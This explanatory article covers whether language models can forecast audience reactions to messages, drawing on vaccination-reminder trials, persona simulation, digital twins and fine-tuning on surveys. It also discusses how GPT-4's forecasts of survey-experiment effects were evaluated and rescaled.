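# Can language models forecast how audiences will interpret and react to a message?

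## What does it mean to forecast an audience's reaction?

Audience simulation means using a large language model to forecast how a group of people will react to a message. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The user gives the model a draft, usually with some description of the readers, and asks what those readers would think, say or do. Writers, companies, campaigns and governments do this before publishing, sometimes instead of running focus groups, surveys and experiments with real recipients, and sometimes to decide which drafts are worth the expense of running them.

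Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, observe that speakers with time to think try out a sentence on an imaginary listener, but are limited by their own experience. They used a language model to simulate the listener instead. In one of their examples, a chief executive has thirty seconds of television time to sell a new phone. The model judges each script on behalf of several audiences, with a different question for each. For media outlets, the question is which script would earn the phone more coverage.

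### Five questions about one text message

In February 2021 UCLA Health, a hospital system in California, began texting reminders to patients who were eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine but had not booked one. One version said that a vaccine was now available and added, "Claim your dose today by making a vaccination appointment here". *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) compared this version with a plainer reminder and with no text.

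Someone drafting such a text might want to forecast five things. The first is what patients will take it to mean. "Claim your dose" could come across as a courtesy, a hint that supplies are short, or the opening line of a scam. The second is what patients will say if asked whether the text is persuasive and whether they would book. The third is whether reading the text will leave them more favourable to vaccination than they would otherwise have been. The fourth is whether they will book and turn up. The fifth is whether they will forward the text, to whom, and what those people will do with it.

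An audience's reaction can be a stated response (what people say they think, feel or would do) or revealed behaviour (what records show them doing, such as booking, clicking, sharing or buying). Attitudes count as stated responses because researchers normally learn about them by asking.

Whichever outcome the author cares about, the text's effect is only the change it causes in that outcome. Among patients who got no reminder, 13.89% had a first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks. A reminder raised that share by 3.57 percentage points. This increase is a treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome between people randomly shown a message and people not shown it. Counting every vaccination among patients who got the text would give roughly five times the number it caused.

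Dai and colleagues also showed the same texts to 3,181 people online and asked about their intentions, which did not match what patients did. The "claim your dose" wording made online readers feel more strongly that the vaccine was already theirs, as intended, but did not detectably raise their stated intention to get vaccinated. Among real patients, it raised the vaccination rate by 1.09 percentage points compared with reminders that lacked it. A two-minute video about the vaccine slightly raised stated interest online but made no detectable difference among patients. One likely reason is that the online participants had to watch the video, while fewer than 21% of the patients chose to. The two samples differed in other ways too, so the cause remains uncertain, but an author who relied on stated intentions would have kept the video and dropped the more effective wording.

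Knowing where people stand is also a separate skill from knowing what will change their minds. Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, asked 1,034 academics, behavioural-science practitioners and laypeople to forecast the results of an experiment on seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. The forecasters' average guesses about how Republicans and Democrats would respond to a baseline message had a correlation of 0.82 with the real answers. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when higher forecasts go with higher results, and near 0 when the two are unrelated.) Their guesses about how far each of the seven messages would shift those answers had a correlation of −0.03. This comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the parties differed a great deal on masks, whereas none of the messages had a detectable effect on either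 party, which left little but noise to forecast. Still, knowing American opinion well could have been enough for the first task without being any help with the second.

Whether people share a message is also distinct from whether it changes what they think or do. A reminder can get patients to book appointments even if none of them forwards it, and a joke can reach millions of people without changing anyone's mind.

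### One patient, one group, everybody

A forecast about a single person is the hardest to make and to check. Records can show whether a particular patient booked after receiving the text, but not whether she would have booked without it, because she either received it or did not. Forecasting an average over many people avoids this problem. It is also easier, because overestimates for some readers cancel underestimates for others.

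An accurate forecast of the average reaction can hide mistakes about subgroups. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 6 points among Democrats and lowers it by 2 among Republicans. In an audience split evenly between the parties, the average effect is a 2-point rise. A forecast of a 2-point rise in both parties would get that average exactly right, but it would mislead anyone writing to Republicans, whose support falls.

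How often this matters depends on the subject. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested eight sets of texts about COVID-19 boosters in a megastudy of 3.66 million pharmacy patients. A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many messages against the same outcome. Across 16 subgroups, defined by traits such as age, sex and insurance, the effects of the eight texts had an average correlation of 0.72, so what worked best for one group tended to work well for the others. The size of the effect varied more. In the UCLA experiment, a reminder raised bookings by 4.4 points more among patients with a recent flu shot than among those without one.

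Forecasters can also predict differences between groups that do not appear. Those in the mask study expected the messages to work better on Democrats than on Republicans, which seems a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not support it.

### Right order, wrong size

In an invented example, a health department has drafted two messages. Message A raises the share of people who intend to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points in a proper experiment, and message B raises it by 4. A language model had forecast increases of 4 and 7 points.

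One way to score the model is pair accuracy, the share of message pairs in which the forecast picks the message that did better. Guessing gives 50%. Here there is only one pair, and the model got it right. Correlation would also be informative if there were fifty messages, but with two it can only be 1 or −1. Doubling every forecast would change neither measure, so neither reveals that the sizes the model forecast are nearly twice the actual ones. Calibration, the agreement between forecast and actual sizes, would reveal this. Calibration also applies to probabilities. If a well-calibrated model gives many drafts a 70% chance of beating their rivals, about seven in ten of them should win.

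If the department has already decided to send one of the two texts, and they cost the same, the model's exaggeration does no harm, because the department still correctly sends B. The exaggeration matters when the decision depends on the size of the effect. Suppose sending B to 100,000 people costs $50,000. The forecast is 7,000 newly willing people, at about $7 each, but the true figure is 4,000, at $12.50 each. If evening clinics could win people over at $10 each, a department relying on the forecast would wrongly spend the money on texts. Exaggerated forecasts also lead to experiments that are too small. The number of participants an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so a trial sized to detect 7 points has only about a third of the people needed to detect 4, and it may well fail to detect the effect of a message that works. Dimant and colleagues give this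 as one of the harms of overoptimistic forecasts.

Now suppose the model had forecast 4 for A and 2 for B. Its average would be exactly right, and a budget based on that average would look sensible. But the department would send A and win over 2,000 people instead of the 4,000 B would have won over.

Exaggerated effects are easier to correct than effects forecast in the wrong order. If a model overstates effects by a consistent, known factor, its forecasts can be rescaled. For example, multiplying by 0.55 turns forecasts of 4 and 7 into 2.2 and 3.85. This rescaling can't correct the order. Nor can a rescaling learned only from surveys convert changes in people's intention to get vaccinated into actual vaccinations, because that requires evidence on behaviour.

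Picking the wrong draft matters more when the drafts' true effects differ more. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested in 2018 and 2020. The average advertisement moved vote choice by between 0.8 and 2.3 points, depending on the type of election, and individual advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average. In the booster megastudy, by contrast, the weakest text achieved roughly 80% of the effect of the strongest once Milkman and colleagues had adjusted for luck.

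### How well people predict without a model

People who write messages for a living are a weak benchmark for forecasting how audiences will react. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects. According to Yale University's press release on the research, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople expected larger effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Long experience and self-declared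 expertise on the issue didn't help.

Behavioural scientists have done somewhat better, mainly at predicting the size of effects. Milkman and colleagues showed their booster texts to 163 of them, all with doctorates, and to 199 laypeople. Both groups ranked an offer of a free ride to the pharmacy first, but the offer added nothing to a plain reminder. Vaccination rose by just under 1 percentage point with the ride offer, while the median expert had forecast 6.6 points and the median layperson about 20. Across all eight texts, the experts' forecasts were 2 to 7 times too high and the laypeople's 6 to 21 times. The experts' forecasts of which texts would work better had a correlation of 0.24 with the results and the laypeople's −0.01, though these correlations are based on only eight texts. The researchers suspect that forecasters failed to allow for how few people were getting boosters at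 all. Only 5.09% of patients got one without a text, so a reminder would probably have a smaller effect than in the earlier studies the experts knew.

Because forecasters overestimate effects so consistently, a prediction of no effect is surprisingly hard to beat. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) tested this with 53 schemes to get gym members to exercise more. It compared the forecasts of 90 practitioners from behavioural-science companies with a rule that every scheme would add zero visits a week. Across the paper as a whole, simple rules of this sort predicted behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists did. A human or machine forecaster who cannot beat the zero rule adds no useful information about the size of an effect. The rule cannot help anyone choose between drafts, because it predicts the same result for all of them.

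The usual remedy for poor intuition is a pretest, in which members of the audience see the drafts and say which is more persuasive. Daniel O'Keefe's 2018 review of this practice covered 151 pairs of messages. The draft rated more persuasive was actually more effective in 58% of pairs, which O'Keefe could not distinguish from chance. Some of the shortfall must come from error in the experiments that measured effectiveness, so even an ideal pretest would not have scored 100%. A language model that picked the more effective message in 65% of pairs would do better than these ratings.

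A more favorable result for pretesting comes from the meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitude after seeing it. But this correlation compares people, and the writer needs to compare messages. Suppose three readers of message A rate its persuasiveness 8, 5 and 2, and their intentions to act are 7, 4 and 1. Three readers of message B give ratings of 7, 4 and 1 and have intentions of 8, 5 and 2. Over the six readers the correlation is above 0.9, because enthusiastic readers give high scores on both measures. Yet A has the higher average rating and B the higher average intention, so a writer who chose by the ratings would pick the wrong message.

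Similarly, real messages that people rate as more persuasive do not always have a greater effect on intentions or behaviour. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested four texts, several of which had beaten a control message on persuasiveness in pretests. None consistently raised people's intentions more than a standard public-health message did. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also measured behaviour, using vaccination records. In an online experiment, texts that explained the new COVID-19 booster or praised patients for their earlier doses scored higher than a simple reminder on both persuasiveness and intention. When sent to patients, they did no detectably better than the reminder. A separate trial in the project used texts that suggested getting a flu shot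 along with the booster. Of 40 people at behavioural-science conferences, 60% expected one of these texts to work best, as did 70% of laypeople. It was the only one of the project's 14 texts that did not do detectably better than sending nothing.

However, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the outcome was attitude, intention or behaviour. This kind of test measures how attitudes or intentions differ between people who saw different messages, rather than asking people which draft persuades. This suggests that such a test is a fair guide to behaviour on average, even though it failed in the booster trials.

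Small effects may explain some of the failures. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, three persuasive messages combined raised intentions by 1.8 points and actual vaccinations by 1.2, and neither figure was clearly distinguishable from zero. Some people may not have acted on their intentions, or the effect could have been weak and the study too small to measure it precisely. Weak effects are normal in this field. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 standard choices, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses, and found that these choices make little difference on average. Many of the message pairs that a forecaster has to compare are therefore probably almost equally persuasive.

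## How is a language model made to answer for an audience?

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, many of which record people's reactions. Product reviews, forum arguments and comment threads show what people read or bought and how they responded, often with hints about who they were. To predict how a complaint about an expensive toothpaste continues, a model has to learn something about what toothpaste buyers want.

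Knowledge gained from text has gaps. People who ignore a message seldom write about ignoring it, and text records what people say far more often than what they do. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that text also rarely states which group its writer belongs to. They cite evidence that models without further training mirror the opinions of wealthy and educated Americans better than those of other groups.

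The methods below differ mainly in how much information about real people they add to what the model has already absorbed.

### Asking for the result

The simplest method is a generic-reader prompt, in which the user shows the model a draft and asks how a reader would react, without saying who the reader is. Alternatively, the user describes a whole experiment and asks the model to predict its result, as one might ask an expert.

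Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so one model's failure is weak evidence that a later model will fail.

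A model can also score high because the test's answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. An early paper on simulated participants, *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, requires that the training data contain nothing from the experiment in question, but acknowledges that this is hard to enforce when someone else trained the model. Contamination can't affect a forecast of the reaction to a new draft, because no results exist yet. But accuracy figures from old experiments may overstate how well the model will do on that draft.

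### Simulating the participants

A user can run the experiment on simulated people instead of asking the model for the result. This relies on persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person with a stated age, politics, job or other traits. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) recounts that in 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed backstories and compared its answers with those of real survey respondents. Most later studies have used simple prompts. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), these typically contain a participant's demographics, the question with its answer choices, and a request for machine-readable output. The template in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) adds the person's earlier questionnaire answers and an instruction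 to give a response that "reflects how this specific person would likely think, feel, and respond".

To forecast a treatment effect, the user draws a profile from the intended audience, shows the model the message and asks the outcome question. The user then asks the same question of the same profile without the message, or with a control message. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the effect on simulated person *i* as

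$$\tau_i = g(t=1;\,x_i) - g(t=0;\,x_i)$$

where *x* is the person's profile, *t* is 1 with the message and 0 without it, and *g* is the model's answer as a number. The forecast is the average of these differences over all the profiles. Unlike a real patient, a simulated one can give both answers.

Users often average over several wordings of the prompt as well, which makes a prompt ensemble. In this invented case, two simulated patients rate from 0 to 100 how likely they are to book a vaccination:

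| Simulated patient | Prompt wording | Plain reminder | "Claim your dose" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse, 68 | First | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Retired nurse, 68 | Second | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Warehouse worker, 27 | First | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Warehouse worker, 27 | Second | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The average difference is 4 points. If three-quarters of the real audience resemble the nurse and the rest resemble the worker, the forecast should weight her average of 3 by three-quarters and the worker's average of 5 by one-quarter, which gives 3.5. Changing the wording moved the nurse's answers by about 10 points. Subtracting one condition from the other removes most of that shift because it affects both, but it does not remove an error that depends on the message.

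The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how closely a model's answers match those of a real group. Suh and colleagues described the same groups to models in three formats: a question and answer about the trait, a first-person biography, and an instruction to answer as if one had the trait. They then measured the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one. With Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, the distance was 0.138 for the question-and-answer format and 0.209 for the instruction. Treating every answer as equally likely would have scored 0.178, so the instruction format, though it looks reasonable, did worse than guessing with no knowledge of the group.

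Averaging over personas has a similar rationale. *Social Agents*, a project that forecasts responses to advertisements, videos and webpages, appeals to the wisdom of crowds, in which different people's errors cancel out. However, every persona runs on the same model, and averaging does not remove errors they all share. In a headline test cited in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026), a panel of ten personas did worse than a single generic-reader prompt.

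The subtraction has a subtler problem, which is that changing the message may also change the kind of person the model simulates. Random assignment ensures that people who get a message resemble, on average, those who don't, but a prompt can't ensure this. Suppose one version of a text quotes a heart specialist. The model may answer as a patient with heart disease when given that version and as a healthy patient when given the other, even though the stated profile is the same. The difference between the answers would then mix the effect of the message with the effect of being ill. Gui and Toubia raised this concern in 2023. Fuller profiles should help, since they leave the model less to fill in.

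### Turning reactions into ratings

When a language model is asked to answer as different people on a scale from 1 to 5, it tends to choose the same rating for nearly all of them. Maier, Rismal and colleagues at PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive found this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025). They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy proposed personal-care products. Most respondents chose 4 or 5. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given the same demographics, it mostly chose 3 and almost never chose 1 or 5.

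Their remedy is semantic similarity rating. The model first writes a short reaction in its own words, such as "I'd probably buy it". A second program, an embedding model, converts this reaction into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same for five anchor sentences, one for each point on the scale, which run from calling a purchase unlikely to expressing an intention to buy. The similarity between the reaction and each anchor is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If *s* with subscript *r* is the similarity to the anchor for rating *r*, the probability of that rating is

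$$p(r) = \frac{s_r - s_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(s_k - s_{\min})}$$

Suppose the similarities to anchors 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.62. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 30%. The average rating is 3.9. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would be almost equal, because embedding models produce fairly similar embeddings for "very likely" and "very unlikely" to buy. The subtraction always gives one rating a probability of zero, and the researchers soften this effect by averaging over six sets of anchors.

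The resulting ratings were distributed much more like people's. GPT-4o's similarity to the real answers rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

Maier and colleagues also report that the method achieves "90% of human test–retest reliability". This figure is a ratio of two correlations across the 57 products, not the share of simulated customers' answers that were right. The researchers randomly split each survey's participants into halves and correlated the products' average ratings in one half with those in the other. They then correlated the model's averages with those of one human half. They repeated this 2,000 times and divided the average of the second correlation by the average of the first. For example, if the two human halves correlate at 0.80 and the model correlates with a half at 0.72, the ratio is 90%.

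A forecast can correlate with one half more strongly than the two halves correlate with each other, because both halves contain sampling noise, so the correlation between halves isn't quite the maximum that the paper takes it to be. If the halves correlate at 0.80, a forecast of every product's true average would correlate with a half at about 0.89, the square root of 0.80, and so score 112%. A better reading of the 90% is that the model ranked the products almost as well as a second survey of 75 to 200 people per product would have.

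The ratio measures only how well the model ranked products by stated intention, not whether it matched any individual, got the average level right or forecast actual purchases. The researchers also tuned the anchor sentences by hand on the same 57 surveys, so they don't know how well those anchors would work on other surveys.

Someone who only wants to rank drafts may not need semantic similarity rating. When GPT-4o read the product descriptions as text instead of images and gave a number directly, its ratio was also about 90%. The method's clearest benefit is a realistic spread of answers, which does not guarantee a good ranking. When the researchers left demographics out of the prompt for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the spread came closer to the human one, but the ratio fell from 92% to 50%. The model now rated nearly every product close to the human average, and its ratings separated the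 products less.

One comparison suggests that the language models were using what they had learned from text. Maier and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on half the surveys, giving it the respondents' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source, but not the product description. That model's ratio on the other half was 65%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating. The researchers think the method works for these products because people discuss them so much online, and they warn against relying on it where such discussion is sparse.

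### Digital twins and fitted mixtures

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person, built from that person's earlier answers or behaviour. It is more specific than a persona made of age, politics and job, which fits millions of people.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 American participants to provide the material for digital twins of them. Each person answered 500 questions over several weeks, spending about 2.4 hours and earning $37. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, classic experiments on biased judgement, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The language model needs no further training to act as a twin. In the example in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the prompt lists each question, its answer options and the option the person chose, and the user adds a new question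 at the end. Park and colleagues instead used transcripts of interviews with more than 1,000 people.

Researchers check a twin against answers that they kept out of its prompt. Toubia and colleagues held back 88 questions and asked the same people those questions again a few weeks later. The second answers agreed with the first by 81.7%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. This figure is the sensible benchmark for twins because people don't answer with perfect consistency. Twins built from these data score about 72%, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a newer study in which twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were based on.

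Simulating a whole audience also requires deciding how many of each kind of person to include. Census proportions are a natural start, but the people who respond to a particular message may be quite unlike the census. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, learn the proportions from an audience's past writing. In their model, the probability of response *y* to text *x* is

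$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\; p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid g_k, x)$$

where *g* with subscript *k* is a persona, *p* with subscript LM is the language model's probability of the response when prompted with that persona, and *π* is the persona's weight. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the text. Say that casual viewers would pan a film 30% of the time and critics 80%. If an action film draws nine casual viewers for every critic, the forecast is 35% bad reviews. If an art-house film with the same two rates draws four casual viewers for every six critics, it is 60%.

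Bui and colleagues group past responses into clusters of similar texts and have a language model summarise each cluster as a persona. A small added network then learns how much weight to give each persona so that the real responses become as probable as possible, while the language model stays unchanged. Each prompt also includes a real past response, chosen with learned weights, to make the output more varied. The method doesn't need to know who wrote what, which helps where privacy matters. In tests on news articles and on film and restaurant reviews, its output resembled real text more closely than the output of other prompting methods did. Those tests did not compare people who saw a message with people who did not, so they don't show whether weighting personas this way improves forecasts of a message's effect.

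### Training on people's answers

Fine-tuning, unlike all these methods, changes the language model itself. It trains the model further on examples of the task, which here are records of human reactions.

Suh and colleagues trained models on opinion polls. Each example pairs a question and a group, such as people living in the American South, with the share of the group that chose each answer. The model assigns a probability to each answer, and training reduces the gap between these probabilities and the real shares:

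$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_{a} p_H(a \mid q,g)\,\log\frac{p_H(a \mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q,g)}\right]$$

Here *q* is the question, *g* is the group and *a* is an answer. *p* with subscript *H* is the share of people in the group who choose that answer, and *p* with subscript *θ* is the probability the model gives it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that is zero when the two distributions match. If a group splits 60 to 40 between two answers and the model gives them probabilities of 50% and 50%, the penalty is 0.02. If the model gives them 90% and 10%, the penalty is 0.31. The penalty is largest when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people choose.

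The training set held 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, with answers broken down by 22 groups. On unseen Pew questions, fine-tuning cut the distance between the model's answers and the real ones by 32–46% compared with the best prompting method. On questions from a different institution's survey, it cut the distance by 39–42%. For Llama-3-70B, the distance on the Pew questions fell from 0.138 to 0.094, while a random resample of the real respondents had a distance of 0.031. Fine-tuning therefore closed about 40% of the gap between prompting and the resample.

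Training also made the models respond properly to descriptions of people. Before training, when the education level in the prompt changed, the answers of Llama-2-7B, a small model, did not change the way real people's answers do. After training they did, even for education levels that were absent from the training data. So when an untuned model, at least a small one, is prompted with a persona, the label may not have the intended effect.

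Polls record where people stand, though, and the forecasters in the mask study knew that well without being able to forecast any shifts. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained on experiments instead. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Each record gives a participant's demographics, what that person saw, the question and the answer. Training raises the probability of the actual answer *r* given the rest of the record *x*, by minimising

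$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(r \mid x)\right]$$

Over many participants this also pushes the model towards the group's distribution of answers.

The researchers trained their models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, came 26% closer to the real distributions of answers than the model they had started from, and 13% closer than GPT-4o with a prompt. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 36% and 15%.) Before this training, the model was no closer to the real distributions than a guess that spread answers evenly over the scale, so some of the gain may come from learning what survey answers generally look like.

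Meanwhile, accuracy for individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. The two results are compatible because, when people with the same demographics answer very differently, always guessing the middle of the scale gives smaller errors than reproducing the real variety. A different form of training, which taught the model to prefer a person's actual answer to one from someone with a different profile, raised individual accuracy to 74% but improved the distributions less.

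The largest gain came when the model had been trained on other conditions from the same experiment. On the held-out conditions, the distance for a small Llama model fell by 71%, to 0.063. The researchers suggest that models predict how a message shifts answers better than they predict the baseline answers, and that training on the same question supplies the baseline. This is encouraging for an organisation that has already tested dozens of messages against one outcome.

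The score still measures how closely answers match, but a message's effect is a difference between answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.063 is larger than the effects of most real messages. If the error is the same in both conditions, it cancels out. If it isn't, it could obscure the effect, and the score can't distinguish these cases. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* makes the same point in its title.

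Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1 70B, was trained on a larger but narrower dataset of over 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The dataset lacks demographics, so a model can learn from it how people in general choose but not how one audience differs from another. Jung and An apply a training objective like that of Suh and colleagues to observed behaviour, namely the clicks that competing headlines received.

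### What data each method needs

| Method | Data about real people | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the result | None | Ordinary prompts |
| Simulated participants | The make-up of the audience | Many prompts |
| Semantic similarity rating | The same, plus past ratings for tuning the anchors | Many prompts and an embedding model |
| Digital twins | Long questionnaires or interviews with each person | Long prompts |
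| Fitted persona mixture | A sample of the audience's writing, without names | The model's output probabilities |
| Fine-tuning on polls | Each group's answers to thousands of questions | The model's internal weights |
| Fine-tuning on experiments | Individual answers, with what each person saw | The model's internal weights |

The amount of data matters less than how closely it resembles what is being forecast. Two hours of questions about personality may include nothing about how a person reads a text from a hospital. More data of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. Suh and colleagues got about three-quarters of the improvement that the full set of polling data gave by using a quarter of it. In the SocSci210 experiments, the benefit levelled off once the model had trained on roughly 10% of each study's participants, or about 200 people in a typical study. That is the size of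 a modest pilot, but the model was learning from 170 studies at once.

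## Can models predict which message will change minds?

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer compared forecasts from simulated participants with the results of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments were all preregistered, meaning that the researchers had put their plans on record in advance. Together they had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects.

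The team then used persona prompting to repeat the experiments on GPT-4, and took the simulated treatment effects as its forecasts.

These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the team's released data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and report a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons about which the original experimenters had a hypothesis. An August 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a slightly higher figure of 0.85, based on an earlier version of the archive with 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

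A correlation can be converted into pair accuracy. If forecasts and effects jointly follow a bell curve, the chance that the forecast picks the larger of two randomly chosen effects is

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation. For 0.81 this gives 80%. However, two effects drawn at random from the archive would usually come from different experiments on different topics. A writer normally has to choose between drafts on the same topic, which is harder.

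Some of the results could have been in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation stayed high for the many studies that were first published or posted after those data ended. It also stayed high with prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That matters for checking the result, because a company can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. Such an average is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, so matching it is a better result than matching a typical forecaster. Lippert and colleagues also found GPT-4 about as accurate as the average forecast of a group of experts, though for only one experiment.

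Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* study that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than either alone. This would make sense if people and the model tend to make different mistakes. For example, if people overestimate a message's effect by 3 points and the model underestimates it by 1, the average of the two forecasts is only 1 point too high.

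### Forecasts about twice too large

GPT-4 was much worse at forecasting the size of effects than at ranking them by size. According to Bickley, its forecasts were about twice as large as the actual effects.

A forecast of twice the true effect is no more accurate than a forecast of zero. If a message raises support for a policy by 4 points, forecasts of 8 and 0 both miss by 4 points. In the reanalysis by Shao and colleagues, GPT-4's squared errors were only 10% lower than those from always predicting zero, despite the correlation of 0.81.

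Rescaling the forecasts restores most of the accuracy lost to exaggeration. Shao and colleagues corrected the forecasts for each experiment by a factor estimated from only the other experiments. The squared errors were then 66% lower than those of the zero rule. Since a factor estimated from some experiments worked on others, GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated fairly consistently across the archive.

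In the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, multiplying every forecast by 0.56 cut the typical error from 10.9 points to 5.3. Suppose GPT-4 forecasts that a message will raise support by 10 points, which the correction reduces to 5.6. If the true effect is 5, the error falls from 5 points to 0.6. If the message is unusually strong and the true effect is 9, the error grows from 1 point to 3.4. Corrections like this help on average, but a user can't tell in advance which forecasts they will make worse. With a typical error of 5.3 points, a corrected forecast of 5.6 is also compatible with a true effect close to zero or one of about 11.

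It is less clear why GPT-4 exaggerates. One plausible reason is that the message takes up much of the prompt, so it strongly influences the answer, whereas a real participant may skim the message or have heard the argument before.

Shao and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4's forecasts came close to the real effect. A forecast passed if the data could rule out, with reasonable confidence, a gap of more than 0.20 standard deviations (SD) between it and the real effect. The SD measures how widely people's answers are spread, so if answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, then 0.20 SD is 5 points. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons. The zero rule passed on 72, because many real effects were close to zero.

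GPT-4 passed 58 times, but a model that ignored the messages and gave equally noisy answers would have passed about 61 times, so the 58 passes are no evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the messages. The evidence that it was responding comes from the 84 comparisons on which the zero rule failed. GPT-4 passed on 16 of those, or 22 after rescaling, while the model that ignored the messages would have passed on fewer than 2.

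The same problem affects forecasts of whether an effect will be statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. GPT-4's forecasts matched the human results on 91 or 110 of the 156 comparisons, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the noise in its answers. Always predicting "not significant" would have matched 93.

### When every message pushes the same way

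Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects less strongly than in the 70 survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

Some of this drop would occur even if the model were equally good at both tasks. In a varied collection of experiments, a forecaster can score well by knowing roughly what each message will do. An argument for higher immigration will probably raise support for it, and an argument against will probably lower it. A moving story may have a much larger effect than a change of a few words. In a megastudy, the messages are usually all meant to move the same outcome in the same direction, so knowing that direction doesn't help rank them, and the remaining differences are small.

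Take an invented forecaster whose errors have an SD of 3 points, whatever the messages. If the true effects have an SD of 4 points, as they might across many topics, the correlation between forecasts and effects is

$$r = \frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2}} = 0.80$$

If the true effects have an SD of only 1 point, the correlation is 0.32. By the earlier formula, pair accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, even though the forecaster's errors are the same size as before. Chance variation in the measured results lowers the correlation further, especially when the true differences are small.

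So a high correlation across many topics is a poor guide to how well a model will choose between ten versions of a vaccination reminder. The megastudy results are more relevant, but matching the experts there is less impressive than it sounds, because experts ranked the booster texts poorly.

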